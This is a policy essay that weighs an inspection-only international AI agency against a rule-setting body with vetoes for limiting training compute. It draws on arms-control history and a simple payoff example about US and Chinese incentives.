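The usual argument for an inspection-only agency is that great powers will not let others write their rules but have accepted inspectors before, so negotiators should ask for the mandate they can get. This holds only if the United States and China can agree on a limit, are unwilling to delegate control over it, and are willing to open their data centres so that inspectors can check it.

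The record supports a more careful version of the claim about control, which is that great powers avoid rule-setting bodies they cannot stop. The United States and China both belong to bodies that can change their obligations, but they usually keep some way to block a decision or opt out of it. The United States can file differences from ICAO standards, and it led the campaign that stalled the IMO's Net-Zero Framework before it could bind anyone. China entered reservations to ICAO's emissions scheme and is now joining on terms it partly shaped. The Montreal Protocol does not let parties opt out of an adjustment, but they have never outvoted a large state on one.

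There is more evidence that governments would accept inspectors than their speeches in 2026 suggest. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Soviet government had dismissed on-site inspection as spying for decades before the treaty. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He has not proposed verifying AI itself, but he evidently does not object to verification in principle.

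The missile treaty also shows that a government can become less keen on inspections when they might reach its own sites. The United States had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. In 1987, once the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, Washington switched to a narrower plan because intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the American government, not for an international agency. Two rivals that want to check on each other may prefer to send their own people, as the United States and China would under Scher and colleagues' treaty. China has never accepted bilateral inspections of this kind for its nuclear arsenal, and the last US-Russian treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026.

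For now, the argument fails because neither government has accepted a limit on training. Kratsios rejected a pause and global governance in the same speech, and Fu did not propose a limit. As of December 2026, Washington appears unwilling to accept either mandate, while Beijing appears willing to discuss a framework whose powers it has not defined.

The American position may last, because the American lead gives Washington a reason to refuse any limit, whoever administers it. But the Soviet reversal on inspections took only a few years, and the convention on nuclear accidents took months. A serious AI accident or a different president could change the American position just as fast. That possibility is a reason to prepare the technical means of verification early, but a weak reason to choose an inspection-only mandate, since a shock large enough to make Washington accept inspectors might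 also make it accept an agency that could tighten the limit.

The practical case also leaves out how a fixed limit loses value. An invented example shows how the smaller mandate can be harder to accept. Suppose a government values restraining its rival at 10 if an agency keeps the limit up to date, but at only 4 if the limit is fixed and better algorithms soon defeat it. The government counts letting inspectors in as a loss of 6 under either treaty, and the risk of being outvoted on a rule-setting council as a further loss of 3. The inspection-only treaty is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so the government would refuse it. The rule-setting treaty is worth 10 − 6 − 3 = 1, so it would join. If it counted inspection as a loss of only 3, it would accept either treaty and still prefer the one with the rule-setter.

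### If they held the veto

A veto would remove most of the risk of losing a vote. In the same example, a government with a veto might value the treaty at 8 instead of 10, because a rival could block useful changes too, but it would no longer lose the 3 for being outvoted. The treaty would then be worth 8 − 6 = 2, the highest of the three values.

History supports this counter-case better than it supports the argument for inspection alone. The UN Charter lets the Security Council impose binding sanctions on any country, which is far more power than the IAEA or ICAO has. The US Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2, when the United States was sure that it could veto any such decision. Smaller states had objected to the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told them that if they defeated the veto, they would also have torn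 up the Charter.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, with no veto, including its own, to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. A proposal today to freeze training compute while another country was ahead would look much the same to China, however fairly the agency voted.

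A two-power council with a veto for each, as in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would avoid that problem, but its rules would also apply to countries without a veto. Fu told the Security Council in 2024 that China opposed letting a few countries decide for the rest, although China has kept its own veto there. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Governments that share her view accepted a Security Council they could not control when they joined the UN, in 1945 or later, but membership also gave them a seat in the General Assembly and recognition as states. Washington and Beijing would have to offer these governments something in return for accepting a compute limit that only the two powers could change, and access to chips is the most obvious candidate.
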